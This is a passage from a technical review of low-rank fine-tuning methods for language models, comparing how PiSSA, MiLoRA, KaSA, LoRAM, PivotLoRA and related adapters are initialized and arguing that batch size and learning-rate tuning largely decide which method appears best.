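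*MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (Rüdiger and Raschka, 2026) removes this difference in size. Its method, minor component adaptation (MiCA), sets the columns of B to the output directions of the r smallest components, each with length one, and freezes them. Only A is trained, starting from zero. The update can therefore change the output only along those r directions, but the change can depend on any input direction. Replacing the minor directions with principal or random ones leaves the starting size and the number of trainable parameters unchanged.

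They trained Qwen2.5-7B on ten OpenAI blog posts published after the model's knowledge cutoff, along with paraphrases of them, and then asked it 300 multiple-choice questions about the posts. The model scored 72.9 percent without this training, 74.2 with principal directions, 73.8 with random ones and 75.6 with minor ones. This supports the minor directions more than the mathematics test does, because random directions don't nearly match them here and score slightly below the principal ones. However, the minor directions lead by only four to six questions, and the random variant used settings that Rüdiger and Raschka had chosen for the minor one.

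Rüdiger and Raschka reported their largest gain on a 300-page history book in German. On 102 questions about it, LLaMA 2-7B scored 27.4 percent before training, 29.4 with LoRA, 30.4 with full fine-tuning and 39.2 with MiCA. The paper's claim of up to 5.9 times more knowledge acquisition comes from comparing MiCA's gain of 11.8 points with LoRA's 2.0. Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so LoRA had learned very little from the book, and the ratio is large mainly because LoRA's gain was so small. They did search for good settings for each method in this experiment. They say that MiCA is not designed for instruction fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over from learning facts to learning how to respond.

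The choice between minor and random directions has a clearer effect on forgetting than on learning. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes training a model on 11 image data sets in turn and measuring how far its accuracy on each had dropped by the end. With rank-128 adapters, the average drop was 4.44 percent for the largest directions, 4.57 percent for random ones and 2.57 percent for the smallest. Avoiding the largest directions was therefore not enough to reduce forgetting. This fits the claim about interference, although the experiment tested skills from earlier fine-tuning and used a different type of model. Wang and colleagues also measured less forgetting with MiLoRA than with LoRA or PiSSA.

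### Replacing the minor components

If the minor components are mostly noise, one could delete them instead of training them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *KaSA*, do this. Their method, knowledge-aware singular-value adaptation, removes the r smallest components from W, freezes the rest and adds a new adapter:

W_p + η·PDQᵀ

P and Q are thin trainable matrices, D is a diagonal matrix of r trainable numbers, and η is a fixed scale. P starts at zero, and Q and D start with random values. Training adds two penalties to the usual loss. One is on the squared entries of D, and the other keeps the columns within each matrix, P and Q, close to perpendicular unit vectors. The adapter therefore has roughly the form of a singular value decomposition, but its starting directions don't come from W.

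KaSA removes the smallest singular components before training begins, so unlike PiSSA and MiLoRA, it does not start from exactly the pretrained model. For diag(10, 3, 0.1) and r = 1, the frozen matrix is diag(10, 3, 0) and the adapter is zero, so the input (1, 2, 5) gives (10, 6, 0) instead of (10, 6, 0.5).

On the commonsense tests, KaSA averaged 81.5 percent with LLaMA 2-7B and 84.6 with LLaMA 3-8B, compared with 79.2 and 81.9 for MiLoRA. Wang, Jiang and colleagues copied the MiLoRA scores from the original paper and describe the settings as identical, but they set α to 64 for KaSA, while MiLoRA's was 32. KaSA also has the two extra penalties, so its lead can't be credited to deleting the minor components. Plain LoRA reached 84.4 percent with LLaMA 2-7B in the *DropLoRA* runs, nearly three points more than KaSA.

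Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested the deletion separately in a smaller experiment with RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. They removed the smallest components and then trained an ordinary LoRA adapter. On six language-understanding tasks from GLUE, this worked better than LoRA on the intact model. On three of these tasks, they also varied how many components they removed in KaSA. Accuracy rose as the number went from 1 to 8 and fell as it went from 8 to 128. Each attention matrix in this model has 768 components, so the best number was about 1 percent of them, similar to the share that MiLoRA trains in LLaMA 2-7B.

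These results support the premise that the very smallest components contain little that is needed for tasks like those in GLUE. They also suggest that only a small part of the weights is dispensable. But GLUE doesn't test rare facts, so it can't show whether the deleted components were noise or long-tail knowledge.

KaSA gives less support to the idea that the minor components offer useful room for learning. Deleting them frees no capacity, because an adapter of rank r can add the same range of updates to W whether they are there or not. KaSA's adapter also isn't tied to the directions left empty, yet it can learn well. This suggests that a component may be unimportant to the model without being a particularly good place to learn.

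Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested the starting point by filling KaSA's adapter with principal or minor components instead of starting it at zero. Starting at zero worked best on all three tasks, and starting from the principal components worked better than starting from the minor ones on two of them, CoLA and RTE. This is evidence against a special role for the minor directions, at least for a small model on these tasks. The group argues that starting from the minor components, as MiLoRA does, introduces noise that slows learning. But any such noise is already in W, and MiLoRA only moves it from the frozen part to the trainable part.

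In the same paper, Wang, Jiang and colleagues also compared MiLoRA with PiSSA on RoBERTa-base, using eight ranks from 1 to 128 and three GLUE tasks. MiLoRA scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases. With DeBERTaV3-base, another small model, the two methods scored almost the same across six tasks, at 87.73 for MiLoRA and 87.80 for PiSSA. The choice of task may matter as much as the choice of model. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (Nejati Manzari, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which starting from the smallest components worked better on one set of questions about medical images, Slake, and starting from the largest worked better on another, PathVQA.

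## What the starting point fixes about direction, size and freedom to move

A short calculation of the first training step separates the effect of the adapter's starting directions from that of its starting size. It also shows how freely training can move the adapter away from its starting components.

### The first training step

Under both methods, the model computes with W = W_res + BA, where W_res is the frozen residual matrix. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and η the learning rate. Plain gradient descent moves the factors to

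B′ = B − ηGAᵀ,  A′ = A − ηBᵀG

Multiplying these out gives the change in the product:

B′A′ − BA = −η(G·AᵀA + B·Bᵀ·G) + η²·GAᵀBᵀG

The last term contains η², so it is usually negligible. Full fine-tuning would change W by −ηG. The adapter uses the same gradient, but AᵀA keeps only the part of G whose input directions A already contains, and BBᵀ keeps only the part whose output directions B already contains.

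Both PiSSA and MiLoRA set B = U√S and A = √S·Vᵀ, so AᵀA = VSVᵀ and BBᵀ = USUᵀ. The singular values therefore act as weights. Write G_jk = u_jᵀGv_k for the part of the gradient that links input direction k of W to output direction j. The first-order change in that link is

−η(s_j + s_k)·G_jk

where s_i equals σ_i if component i is in the adapter and zero if it isn't. The choice of components determines which weights are non-zero, and the singular values determine how large they are. If the factors had length one instead of √σ, every weight would be 0, 1 or 2, whichever components the adapter started from.

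For the matrix diag(10, 3, 0.1) and r = 1, entry (1,3) is the effect of the third input on the first output.

| Entries of W | PiSSA | MiLoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,2) and (2,1) | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,3) and (3,1) | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| (2,2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (2,3) and (3,2) | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| (3,3) | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

Each method can change five of the nine entries at first order, and both can change (1,3) and (3,1). PiSSA can change (1,3) by training only A to use the third input, because its B already affects the first output. MiLoRA can change it by training only B to affect the first output, because its A already uses the third input. At the same learning rate, PiSSA's step on this entry is 100 times as large as MiLoRA's.

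If every entry of G is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, the first step of PiSSA lowers entry (1,1) from 10 to 9.801 and entry (1,3) from 0 to −0.099. It also raises entry (2,3) by 0.001, through the term in η². The first step of MiLoRA lowers entry (3,3) from 0.1 to 0.09801 and entry (1,3) from 0 to −0.00099. All the entries of A and B are then non-zero, so from the second step on, either adapter can change any entry of W at first order.

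Neither method, then, confines training to its starting components, even in the first step. In a matrix with 4,096 components and r = 64, the first-order formula shows that this step can change 520,192 of the 16.8 million links between an input and an output direction, or about 3 percent. Only 4,096 of these 520,192 links connect two directions in the adapter. The other 99 percent connect a direction in the adapter with one outside it.

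The small example exaggerates how much PiSSA and MiLoRA have in common. In the large matrix, they share only 8,192 links, less than 2 percent of those each can reach. They therefore begin by changing almost entirely different parts of the matrix, though both can later change other parts.

### Step size under Adam

The weights above apply to plain gradient descent, but Meng et al. and Wang et al. both trained with AdamW. On the first step, Adam moves each entry with a non-zero gradient by about η, however large that gradient is. The change in BA is then roughly ΔB·A + B·ΔA, where the entries of ΔA and ΔB are close to ±η or zero. This change scales with the length of the factors, √σ, rather than with σ as in gradient descent. In the example, PiSSA changes entry (1,3) by about 3.16η and MiLoRA by about 0.316η, a ratio of 10 compared with 100 under gradient descent.

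Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this in *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*. Multiplying a factor by k and dividing the adapter's scale by k leaves the output unchanged. Training then follows the same path if that factor's learning rate is multiplied by k² under plain gradient descent, or by k under Adam. The proof ignores the small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero.

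In the LLaMA 2-7B query matrix from the earlier sections, the top 64 singular values are on average about four times as large as the others. Starting from principal components would therefore give steps about four times as large as starting from randomly chosen ones under plain gradient descent, and about twice as large under Adam.

Training also depends on how the starting product is divided between B and A. In their survey of low-rank adaptation, Li and colleagues illustrate this with two numbers, x and y, and the loss ½(xy − 1)². The starting points (2, 2) and (1, 4) have the same product, 4, and so the same loss. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the product is about 4 − 24η from the first and 4 − 51η from the second. The starting matrix BA therefore does not by itself determine how training proceeds. PiSSA and MiLoRA both give each factor √σ, so this does not distinguish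 them from each other.

Smaller factors can also turn away from their starting directions in fewer steps. In the example, MiLoRA's A starts as (0, 0, 0.316). At Wang and colleagues' learning rate of 3e-4, Adam could raise its first entry to 0.316 in about 1,050 steps if the gradient kept its sign. The row would then point 45 degrees away from the minor direction. PiSSA's A starts with an entry of 3.16 and would need ten times as many steps to turn as far.

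The original experiments differed greatly in how far the adapters could move. At Meng and colleagues' settings, a typical entry of PiSSA's B started larger than the total distance it could move during the run, so the adapter had to stay near its starting directions. In Wang and colleagues' main mathematics run, about 100 steps in a consistent direction could move an entry by that typical starting value, and the run lasted 74,000 steps.

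### Where the updates end up

Wang and colleagues compared the final update ΔW from each method's long mathematics run with the pretrained matrix W. They took the top 64 singular vectors of ΔW, which are its main input and output directions, and calculated the size of the part of W along them. A high value means that the update acts on directions that were already strong in W. They did this for the query matrix and the feed-forward down projection in layer 16 of LLaMA 2-7B.

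| Directions taken from | Query: size of W along them | Query: size of update | Feed-forward: size of W along them | Feed-forward: size of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W itself | 43.64 | – | 33.34 | – |
| Random matrix | 1.50 | – | 1.17 | – |
| LoRA's update | 1.82 | 68.18 | 1.32 | 77.02 |
| MiLoRA's update | 1.86 | 44.95 | 1.29 | 56.61 |
| PiSSA's update | 17.57 | 55.79 | 6.98 | 74.34 |

On this measure, ordinary LoRA's update overlaps with the principal components about as little as MiLoRA's does, and both overlap only slightly more than random directions would. These figures therefore don't support the argument for MiLoRA that LoRA's random start leads training to overwrite the principal components.

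PiSSA's update overlaps much more, as expected, but it has also moved far from the principal directions. If its main directions were still the principal ones, its overlap on the query matrix would be 43.64. The measured overlap is 17.57, and the square of this value is about 16 percent of the square of 43.64. For the feed-forward matrix, the same ratio of squares is about 4 percent.

The measure can miss some interference, though, because it is high only if an update's input and output directions match the same strong components. Suppose W is diag(10, 3, 0.1) and an update changes only entry (1,3). The overlap is zero because W has a zero in that position. But the update adds a multiple of the third input to the first output, so it changes the output of the largest component whenever the third input is active.

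A second comparison by Wang and colleagues covers only the output directions. It scores the similarity between two sets of directions from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for the same space. PiSSA's updates were close to the top singular vectors of W, while those of LoRA and MiLoRA were not. MiLoRA's were closer to the bottom singular vectors, most clearly in the feed-forward matrices. Starting from the minor components therefore still influenced the update's directions at the end of training, even though the first measure showed little difference from a random start.

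Wang and colleagues also divide the size of each update by the size of W along the same directions and call the result the amplification factor. For the query matrix, it is 37.46 for LoRA, 24.17 for MiLoRA and 3.18 for PiSSA. They conclude from the first two figures that MiLoRA has less impact on features already in W. But the overlaps of LoRA and MiLoRA are nearly equal, so the difference comes from the size of the updates, and LoRA's adapter had twice the scaling factor in these runs. PiSSA's factor is the lowest only because its directions were already strong in W.

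All three updates are large compared with the whole query matrix, which has a size of 97.36. MiLoRA's update is nearly half that size and LoRA's is more than two thirds. MiLoRA's adapter started with the matrix's 64 smallest components, whose combined size can't have been above about 11, so most of what it contained by the end of training was new.

### Size as the explanation for the gains

If starting directions affect a long training run so little, the benefit of starting from singular components may come from size alone. Zhang and colleagues argue this in *The Primacy of Magnitude*. They offer a theory of why size matters, in addition to the sine-wave experiment described in the section on PiSSA.

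One analysis treats the gradient as fresh random noise at every step and calculates how quickly the average squared entry of the update grows. When B starts at zero, LoRA's update grows r/n times as fast as that of full fine-tuning, where r is the rank and n is the width of the input. For a rank of 16 and a width of 4,096, that is 1/256 as fast. Larger starting factors speed up the growth. In a test on a small five-layer network, the factors hardly changed in size while the loss fell, so their starting size continued to determine how fast the update grew.

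The calculation makes the strong assumption that gradients are random noise. Real gradients are partly correlated from one step to the next, and Adam rescales them, so the calculation is better evidence about which adapters move faster than about how far they will move.

Zhang and colleagues used the theory to design an initialization called LoRAM, which fills both factors with sine waves instead of decomposing W. It scales them so that the squared size of BA is a fraction log r/log n of the squared size of W, where n is the smaller dimension of W. At rank 64 and a width of 4,096, this fraction is one half, compared with about a fifth for PiSSA's adapter on the LLaMA 2-7B query matrix, so LoRAM's adapter would start out larger there. On GSM8K, LoRAM scored 40.32 percent and PiSSA 37.68 at rank 16, and the two were almost level at rank 128, at 51.12 and 51.48.

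The effect was much larger on RTE, a small language-understanding task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another and guessing gives about 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-base on it for three epochs. LoRA learned almost nothing, scoring 50.18 percent, and MiLoRA scored 54.87, while PiSSA reached 74.36 and LoRAM 74.72. LoRAM starts from sine waves that are the same for every model, and it did as well as PiSSA, which starts from the principal components. Knowledge in the principal directions is therefore not needed to explain PiSSA's result.

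Size did not explain the results for every starting point tested. LoRA-GA takes its directions from the gradient of the loss on the new task, and CorDA takes them from both W and each layer's inputs. Replacing these directions with sine waves of the same size lowered GSM8K accuracy considerably.

| Start | Own directions, rank 16 | Sine waves, rank 16 | Own directions, rank 128 | Sine waves, rank 128 |
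|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorDA | 36.2 | 30.7 | 44.5 | 40.3 |
| LoRA-GA | 45.7 | 30.9 | 54.4 | 50.8 |

Zhang and colleagues regard LoRA-GA as support for their principle because they can prove that its directions give the largest possible gradients for factors of a fixed size. But this would mean that direction makes the updates large, so size and direction would not be competing explanations. Together with the earlier results for PiSSA and MiLoRA, the table supports the narrower claim that size accounts for nearly all the benefit when the directions come only from W, and much less when they come from data.

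They call size the primary factor, not the only one, and they don't claim that a larger start is always better. Multiplying LoRA-GA's output by √r raised its GSM8K score from 45.7 to 51.5 at rank 16 but lowered it from 54.4 to 53.6 at rank 128. A larger start can require a lower learning rate, since a larger start and a higher learning rate both increase the size of the steps.

### When direction matters

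Theory suggests that some starting directions can speed up training. Li and colleagues review a simplified problem in which training must reconstruct a known target matrix from two thin factors. Let κ be the ratio of the target's largest singular value to its smallest. Gradient descent from a small random start needs a number of steps proportional to κ⁴, but only κ² if one factor starts in the target's column space. In fine-tuning, the target corresponds to the best update for the new task, which nobody knows in advance. PiSSA and MiLoRA take their starting directions from W instead, so they gain this speedup only if the best update lies near the components of W they choose.

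In *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026) looked for directions in the training data instead. They ran the unmodified model on the training examples and recorded the inputs to each adapted layer at the positions used for prediction. They set the rows of A to the directions in which these inputs vary most, and set B to zero. After three epochs, their method, PivotLoRA, replaced the rows of A with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space, and adjusted B so that BA stayed the same.

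The main experiment compared 13 methods on BERT-base, a small language model from Google, using six text-classification tasks with 16 to 256 labelled examples. Each of the 30 combinations of task and number of examples had three runs. PivotLoRA scored higher than LoRA in 29 of the combinations, whereas LoRAM did so in six and PiSSA in two. With 64 examples, the mean score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.575 for PivotLoRA, 0.488 for LoRA, 0.434 for LoRAM and 0.426 for PiSSA.

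The advantage of PivotLoRA shrank as the number of examples grew.

| Task and model | Training examples | Mean gain over LoRA, in points | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, BERT-base | 16 to 64 | 6.9 | 18 of 18 |
| Classification, BERT-base | 128 or 256 | 3.2 | 11 of 12 |
| Classification, BERT-base | Full data | 0.4 | 3 of 6 |
| Classification, Llama 7B and 8B | 64 | 3.8 | 5 of 5 |
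| Classification, Llama 7B and 8B | 256 | 0.4 | 2 of 5 |
| Reasoning, Llama 3.1-8B | 128 | 4.1 | 2 of 2 |
| Summarization, GPT-2 | 64 or 256 | 0.3 | 3 of 4 |

Subedi and colleagues explain the pattern with two conditions. There must be few examples compared with the number of input dimensions, and the starting directions must contain information about the task. The second condition follows from the first training step, which changes BA by −ηG·AᵀA when B starts at zero, so the adapter can respond only to differences between inputs that lie along the rows of A. To measure how well a start meets this condition, they calculate the share of the variation between class averages that lies along those rows. Eight random directions in a 768-dimensional space capture about 1 percent on average, while the directions from the data captured up to 84 percent. Across seven tasks, this share had a correlation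 of 0.93 with PivotLoRA's gain over LoRA.

The first condition has less theoretical support. Their error bound shows that fewer examples make the estimated directions less reliable, which should reduce the benefit of starting from them, but they argue that the adapter then depends more on where it starts. In the BERT experiments, the number of examples also determined the length of training. With 15 epochs and a batch size of 16, 16 examples give only 15 steps, and 256 give 240. Direction may have mattered most with few examples because the adapter had too few steps to learn good directions.

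The size of the effect is also uncertain. To isolate direction, Subedi and colleagues gave a random start the same learning rates as the data-based start, with B learning about 16 times as fast as A. On three tasks with 64 examples, the random start scored 0.444, 0.571 and 0.028, while the data-based start scored 0.751, 0.769 and 0.268. But ordinary LoRA, which also starts from random directions, scored higher than the random start in a separate run, at 0.634, 0.633 and 0.183, so the high learning rate for B probably harmed the random start.

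A sweep over learning rates gives a fairer comparison. With 64 examples, the mean score over the same three tasks was 0.655 for the data-based start without the later adjustment and 0.636 for LoRA+, which combines a random start with the same faster rate for B. Tuning the learning rate raised ordinary LoRA's score from about 0.48 to 0.622. Good starting directions then added about 0.02 to 0.03, and the adjustment after three epochs added about 0.01 more.

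Starting size can't fully account for PivotLoRA's results, since its A began about 70 times smaller than LoRA's in the BERT experiments. Size did affect LoRA's score, though. Because of how the code stored LoRA's A, it was about ten times larger than in the standard version. When Subedi and colleagues ran the standard version, the mean score with 64 examples fell from 0.488 to 0.438. LoRAM with its official settings scored almost the same, at 0.433.

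For generated answers, Llama 3.1-8B was trained on 128 examples, with one learning rate for both factors. Accuracy on GSM8K was 28.7 percent with LoRA and 33.2 percent with PivotLoRA. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, it was 64.1 percent with LoRA and 67.7 percent with PivotLoRA. These runs tested the whole procedure, so part of the gain may come from the adjustment of factor A after three epochs.

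None of this favours the singular directions of W. PiSSA's directions did worse than LoRA's random ones in almost every few-shot comparison, and Subedi and colleagues didn't test MiLoRA. They found that direction can matter when it is chosen using task data, but neither PiSSA nor MiLoRA chooses its directions that way.

### Keeping the update inside a subspace

PiSSA and MiLoRA choose a starting point and leave the rest to training. Other methods restrict the update permanently. *LoRA-XS* (2024) describes an adapter that freezes the top r singular vectors of W and trains only a small square matrix R between them. Apart from fixed weights from the singular values, the update is

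ΔW = U_r·R·V_rᵀ

With r = 1, this adapter can change only entry (1,1) of diag(10, 3, 0.1), however long training lasts. With r = 2, it can change the four entries in the top-left corner, but the third input can never affect the adapter's output. PiSSA could change entry (1,3) on its first step and every other entry soon after. The restriction greatly reduces the number of trainable parameters. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 64, R has 4,096 entries, while an ordinary LoRA adapter has 524,288.

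*SVFT* (2024) restricts the update in a different way. It keeps all the singular vectors of W fixed, selects some of the possible pairs of an output and an input direction, and trains one coefficient for each pair:

ΔW = Σ m_jk·u_jv_kᵀ, summed over the selected pairs

If the two singular vectors in each selected pair (j, k) come from the same component, so that j = k, training changes only the singular values. Adding the pair (1, 3) would let the third input direction affect the first output direction. The SVFT paper reports up to 96 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning while training 0.006 to 0.25 percent of the parameters, compared with up to 85 percent for earlier methods that trained 0.03 to 0.8 percent. An update built from the singular vectors of W can therefore work well with few trained parameters. But SVFT can use components from the whole ranking, so this result isn't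 evidence for choosing either the largest or the smallest.

Restricted adapters could test the effect of direction more cleanly than PiSSA and MiLoRA, because training can't replace poorly chosen vectors. The frozen factors would need to be the same size for top, bottom and random vectors. Otherwise, changing the vectors would also change the size of the steps, as it does in PiSSA and MiLoRA.

MiCA, the method of Rüdiger and Raschka, comes close to such a test because its frozen output directions all have the same length. In their experiment with recent blog posts, using the minor directions led to only a few more correct answers than using the principal or random ones. The choice between minor and principal directions therefore made only a small difference, even when training could not leave the chosen output directions.

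## How tuning decides which method wins

Wang and colleagues suspected that PiSSA's reported lead came from its training settings, so they ran the comparison twice, once with the settings from the PiSSA paper and once with their own. Both times, they trained LLaMA 2-7B with rank-128 adapters for one epoch on 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Settings | LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA |
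|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | PiSSA's | 41.5 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| | MiLoRA's | 56.6 | 51.3 | 58.6 |
| MATH | PiSSA's | 5.8 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| | MiLoRA's | 10.8 | 10.4 | 11.6 |
| Average | PiSSA's | 23.6 | 29.4 | 22.6 |
| | MiLoRA's | 33.7 | 30.8 | 35.1 |

PiSSA and MiLoRA each win under their own inventors' settings. Switching from PiSSA's settings to MiLoRA's raises the average score by 12.5 points for MiLoRA and 10.1 for LoRA, but only 1.4 for PiSSA, whose GSM8K score doesn't change. Wang and colleagues conclude that PiSSA's settings make adapters learn too slowly, and that MiLoRA is markedly better when the settings are appropriate.

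The results support the first conclusion better than the second, because two settings can't show the best that each method can do. The rerun also changed many things at once, any of which could have contributed to the reversal. The MiLoRA settings raise the learning rate from 2e-5 to 3e-4 and cut the batch size from 128 to 16, which increases the number of steps from about 780 to 6,250. Together, these changes let Adam move an entry of the adapter about 120 times as far. The settings also differ in the learning-rate schedule, the warm-up, the use of dropout (randomly switching off inputs during training), which matrices get adapters, and LoRA's scaling factor.

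### The effect of batch size

*Beware of the Batch Size* compares LoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA at nine batch sizes. It fine-tunes LLaMA 2-7B with rank-128 adapters on the first 100,000 examples of MetaMathQA and tests on GSM8K. For each batch size, it searches for the best learning rate between 1e-5 and 3e-3, and it averages the results over three runs.

PiSSA scored higher than MiLoRA at large batch sizes, and MiLoRA scored higher at small ones. Plain LoRA was close to both throughout, and at its best batch size it beat the best results of both. Changing the batch size alone could shift accuracy by more than ten points, more than most of the differences between methods in the original papers.

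These runs all used each example once, so a larger batch also meant fewer steps. The 100,000 examples give 6,250 steps at a batch size of 16, but only about 195 at 512. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained LoRA for exactly 200 steps at every batch size. Larger batches now did better because the model saw more examples, though the gains eventually levelled off. The researchers concluded that large batches had done poorly partly because they allowed too few steps.

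This suggests an explanation for PiSSA's lead at large batch sizes. When a run has only a few hundred steps, LoRA needs a high learning rate to change the weights enough, and training becomes unstable if the rate is too high. PiSSA's larger starting factors allow the same amount of change at a lower rate. The study didn't test this explanation directly.

The best batch size hardly depended on the adapter's rank, between 32 and 256, or on the model's size, 7 or 13 billion parameters. It did depend on the amount of data, with larger training sets tolerating larger batches over a range of 25,000 to 200,000 examples. The researchers therefore recommend choosing the batch size with a small model and a low rank, but with the full data set.

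They support this with a calculation of the gradient noise scale, which compares the variation between the gradients of single examples with the size of the average gradient. A high value means that averaging over a large batch is worthwhile. For a simple linear model with N examples and rank r, they prove that the expected value is

rN/(r − 2)

The noise scale is 1.07N at rank 32 and 1.01N at rank 256, so it depends almost entirely on the amount of data. However, the labels in the paper's model are random and unrelated to the inputs, so the average gradient is pure sampling noise, which shrinks as N grows. In a task with something to learn, the average gradient would approach a fixed size, and the noise scale would stop growing. A simpler reason for the dependence on data is that doubling the data doubles the number of steps at any given batch size.

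### The effect of learning rate

*Learning Rate Matters* compares plain LoRA with nine variants, including PiSSA and MiLoRA. A group from National Taiwan University, Academia Sinica and IBM Research trained them on Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, LLaMA 2-7B and LLaMA 2-13B. They tried up to 16 learning rates for each combination of method, model and task, spaced four to every factor of ten. They kept most other settings as in the PiSSA paper and gave every method a scaling factor of one.

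The group also checked how 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants had chosen their settings. It counted a learning rate as tuned only if the paper had tried at least three values for plain LoRA. By this standard, 46 of the 64 papers hadn't tuned it, including the papers on PiSSA and MiLoRA. Only one paper had varied the learning rate, the batch size and the rank.

The Gemma-3-1B results show how much tuning can matter. The table gives selected scores from rank-128 runs, averaged over GSM8K and MATH and over three repeats.

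| Batch size | Learning rate | LoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2e-5 | 6.95 | 9.57 | 11.80 |
| 64 | 1.1e-3 | 19.83 | 17.93 | 15.53 |
| 64 | Best for each method | 20.46 | 20.03 | 20.68 |

At the low learning rate, PiSSA is well ahead and LoRA is last. At the high rate, the order is reversed. With each method at its best rate, all three score within 0.65 points of each other, which is less than the standard deviation of PiSSA's or LoRA's score across repeats. A paper that reported only one of the first two rows could present PiSSA as a large improvement or as a failure, depending on the row.

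The methods work over similarly wide ranges of learning rates, but LoRA's range is higher than the other two. At a batch size of 64, LoRA scores above 18.5 at rates from 3.6e-4 to 1.1e-3, MiLoRA from 2e-4 to 6.3e-4, and PiSSA from 1.1e-4 to 6.3e-4. In one example, the group asked the fine-tuned Gemma model how many quintets of three boys and two girls a band could form from eight boys and six girls. At a batch size of 16, the model gave the correct answer, 840, at rates from 2e-4 to 6.3e-4 with LoRA and from 6.3e-5 to 2e-4 with PiSSA.

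### Explaining the rerun

The group used the same data, rank and tests as Wang and colleagues, so its results for LLaMA 2-7B help explain their table. The group's results come from single runs.

| Batch size | Learning rate | LoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2e-5 | 22.69 | 22.14 | 29.84 |
| 16 | 1.1e-4 | 35.45 | 35.22 | 35.83 |
| 16 | 2e-4 | 35.91 | 36.02 | 32.89 |
| 16 | 3.6e-4 | 35.10 | 34.71 | 27.90 |

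The averages in the first row closely match those Wang and colleagues found under PiSSA's settings, which were 23.6 for LoRA, 22.6 for MiLoRA and 29.4 for PiSSA. Their own learning rate, 3e-4, is between those in the last two rows, and their averages for MiLoRA and PiSSA also fall between the averages in those rows.

PiSSA's best result is in the second row, at a learning rate that neither original paper used for its main mathematics comparison. The rate in PiSSA's own settings was too low even for PiSSA, and the rate in MiLoRA's settings was too high, so PiSSA scored only slightly better under MiLoRA's settings. LoRA and MiLoRA gained much more from the change because MiLoRA's rate was close to the best rate for both.

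LoRA's average of 33.7 under MiLoRA's settings is lower than these results would suggest, and the doubled scaling factor may be the reason. It acts like a doubled learning rate for LoRA's B, by the equivalence that Zhang and colleagues proved, so B was in effect training at 6e-4. LoRA's average fell to 27.41 in the *Learning Rate Matters* runs when A and B both trained at about that rate. The settings also differed in other ways, so this explanation is only likely, but it could account for much of MiLoRA's 1.4-point lead over LoRA.

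### Whether batch size or learning rate matters more

The two studies disagree about which setting is more important. *Learning Rate Matters* recommends fixing a small or medium batch size and tuning the learning rate. Its evidence includes PiSSA's results on Gemma, where the best of three batch sizes gave 16.1 percent at a learning rate of 2e-5, while the best learning rate gave more than 20.6 percent at each of the batch sizes 16, 64 and 128.

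*Beware of the Batch Size* replies that this conclusion rests on too few batch sizes. It argues that no learning rate can make up for a badly chosen batch size, and that leaving the batch size untuned creates false differences between methods.

The data from the two studies are more compatible than this exchange suggests. Between batch sizes of 16 and 128, tuning the learning rate removed nearly all the differences on Gemma. But when *Learning Rate Matters* extended its tests of LoRA and PiSSA to a batch size of 512, accuracy began to fall at 256, even with the best learning rate. At batch sizes of 256 and above, a run on 100,000 examples has fewer than 400 steps. The learning rate can compensate for the batch size only with enough steps.

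If the learning rate is fixed, the batch size alone can reverse the ranking. These are the Gemma scores at a rate of 3.6e-4.

| Batch size | LoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19.93 | 19.40 | 16.10 |
| 128 | 18.58 | 19.70 | 20.65 |

With the small batch, the run has eight times as many steps as with the large batch, and this learning rate is too high for PiSSA. With the large batch, the same rate is PiSSA's best but is still too low for LoRA. Changing the batch size has much the same effect here as changing the learning rate.

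It is less clear whether PiSSA has an advantage at large batch sizes once the learning rate is tuned. On LLaMA 2-7B, *Learning Rate Matters* reports MiLoRA ahead of PiSSA by 0.19 points at a batch size of 16 and PiSSA ahead by 0.08 points at 128. This matches the pattern the Pohang researchers found, but the differences are far too small to be meaningful in single runs. If the crossover is real, it probably requires batches larger than 128.

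The studies also give different rules for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size. *Learning Rate Matters* describes the best rate as proportional to the batch size. But when the batch size on Gemma increased eightfold, from 16 to 128, the best rate rose by a factor of 5.6 for LoRA and 3.2 for PiSSA and MiLoRA. The factor of 3.2 is closer to the square root of eight (about 2.8) than to eight. *Beware of the Batch Size* reports that LoRA's best rate first rises with the batch size and then falls, though this result comes from a single run at each setting. Neither study supports reusing a learning rate at a different batch size without checking.

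### Speed and peak accuracy

PiSSA outperforms LoRA at low learning rates because it learns faster. In the LLaMA 2-7B runs with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 2e-5, PiSSA scored about seven points more than LoRA after the same number of steps. But when LoRA's rate was 6.3e-4, it reached 35.66 percent in that number of steps, nearly six points more than PiSSA at 2e-5. Raising LoRA's learning rate therefore improved the score more than switching to PiSSA at 2e-5 would have.

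If PiSSA learned faster at every learning rate, it should still win when training is very short. *Learning Rate Matters* tested this on Gemma with 5,000 to 395,000 training examples and a batch size of 64, so the shortest runs had only about 78 steps. As the amount of data grew, LoRA and its variants improved at almost the same pace when their learning rates were tuned. The results were also similar after one, two and three epochs on 100,000 examples. So although PiSSA starts faster at a given low learning rate, LoRA can match it with a higher one.

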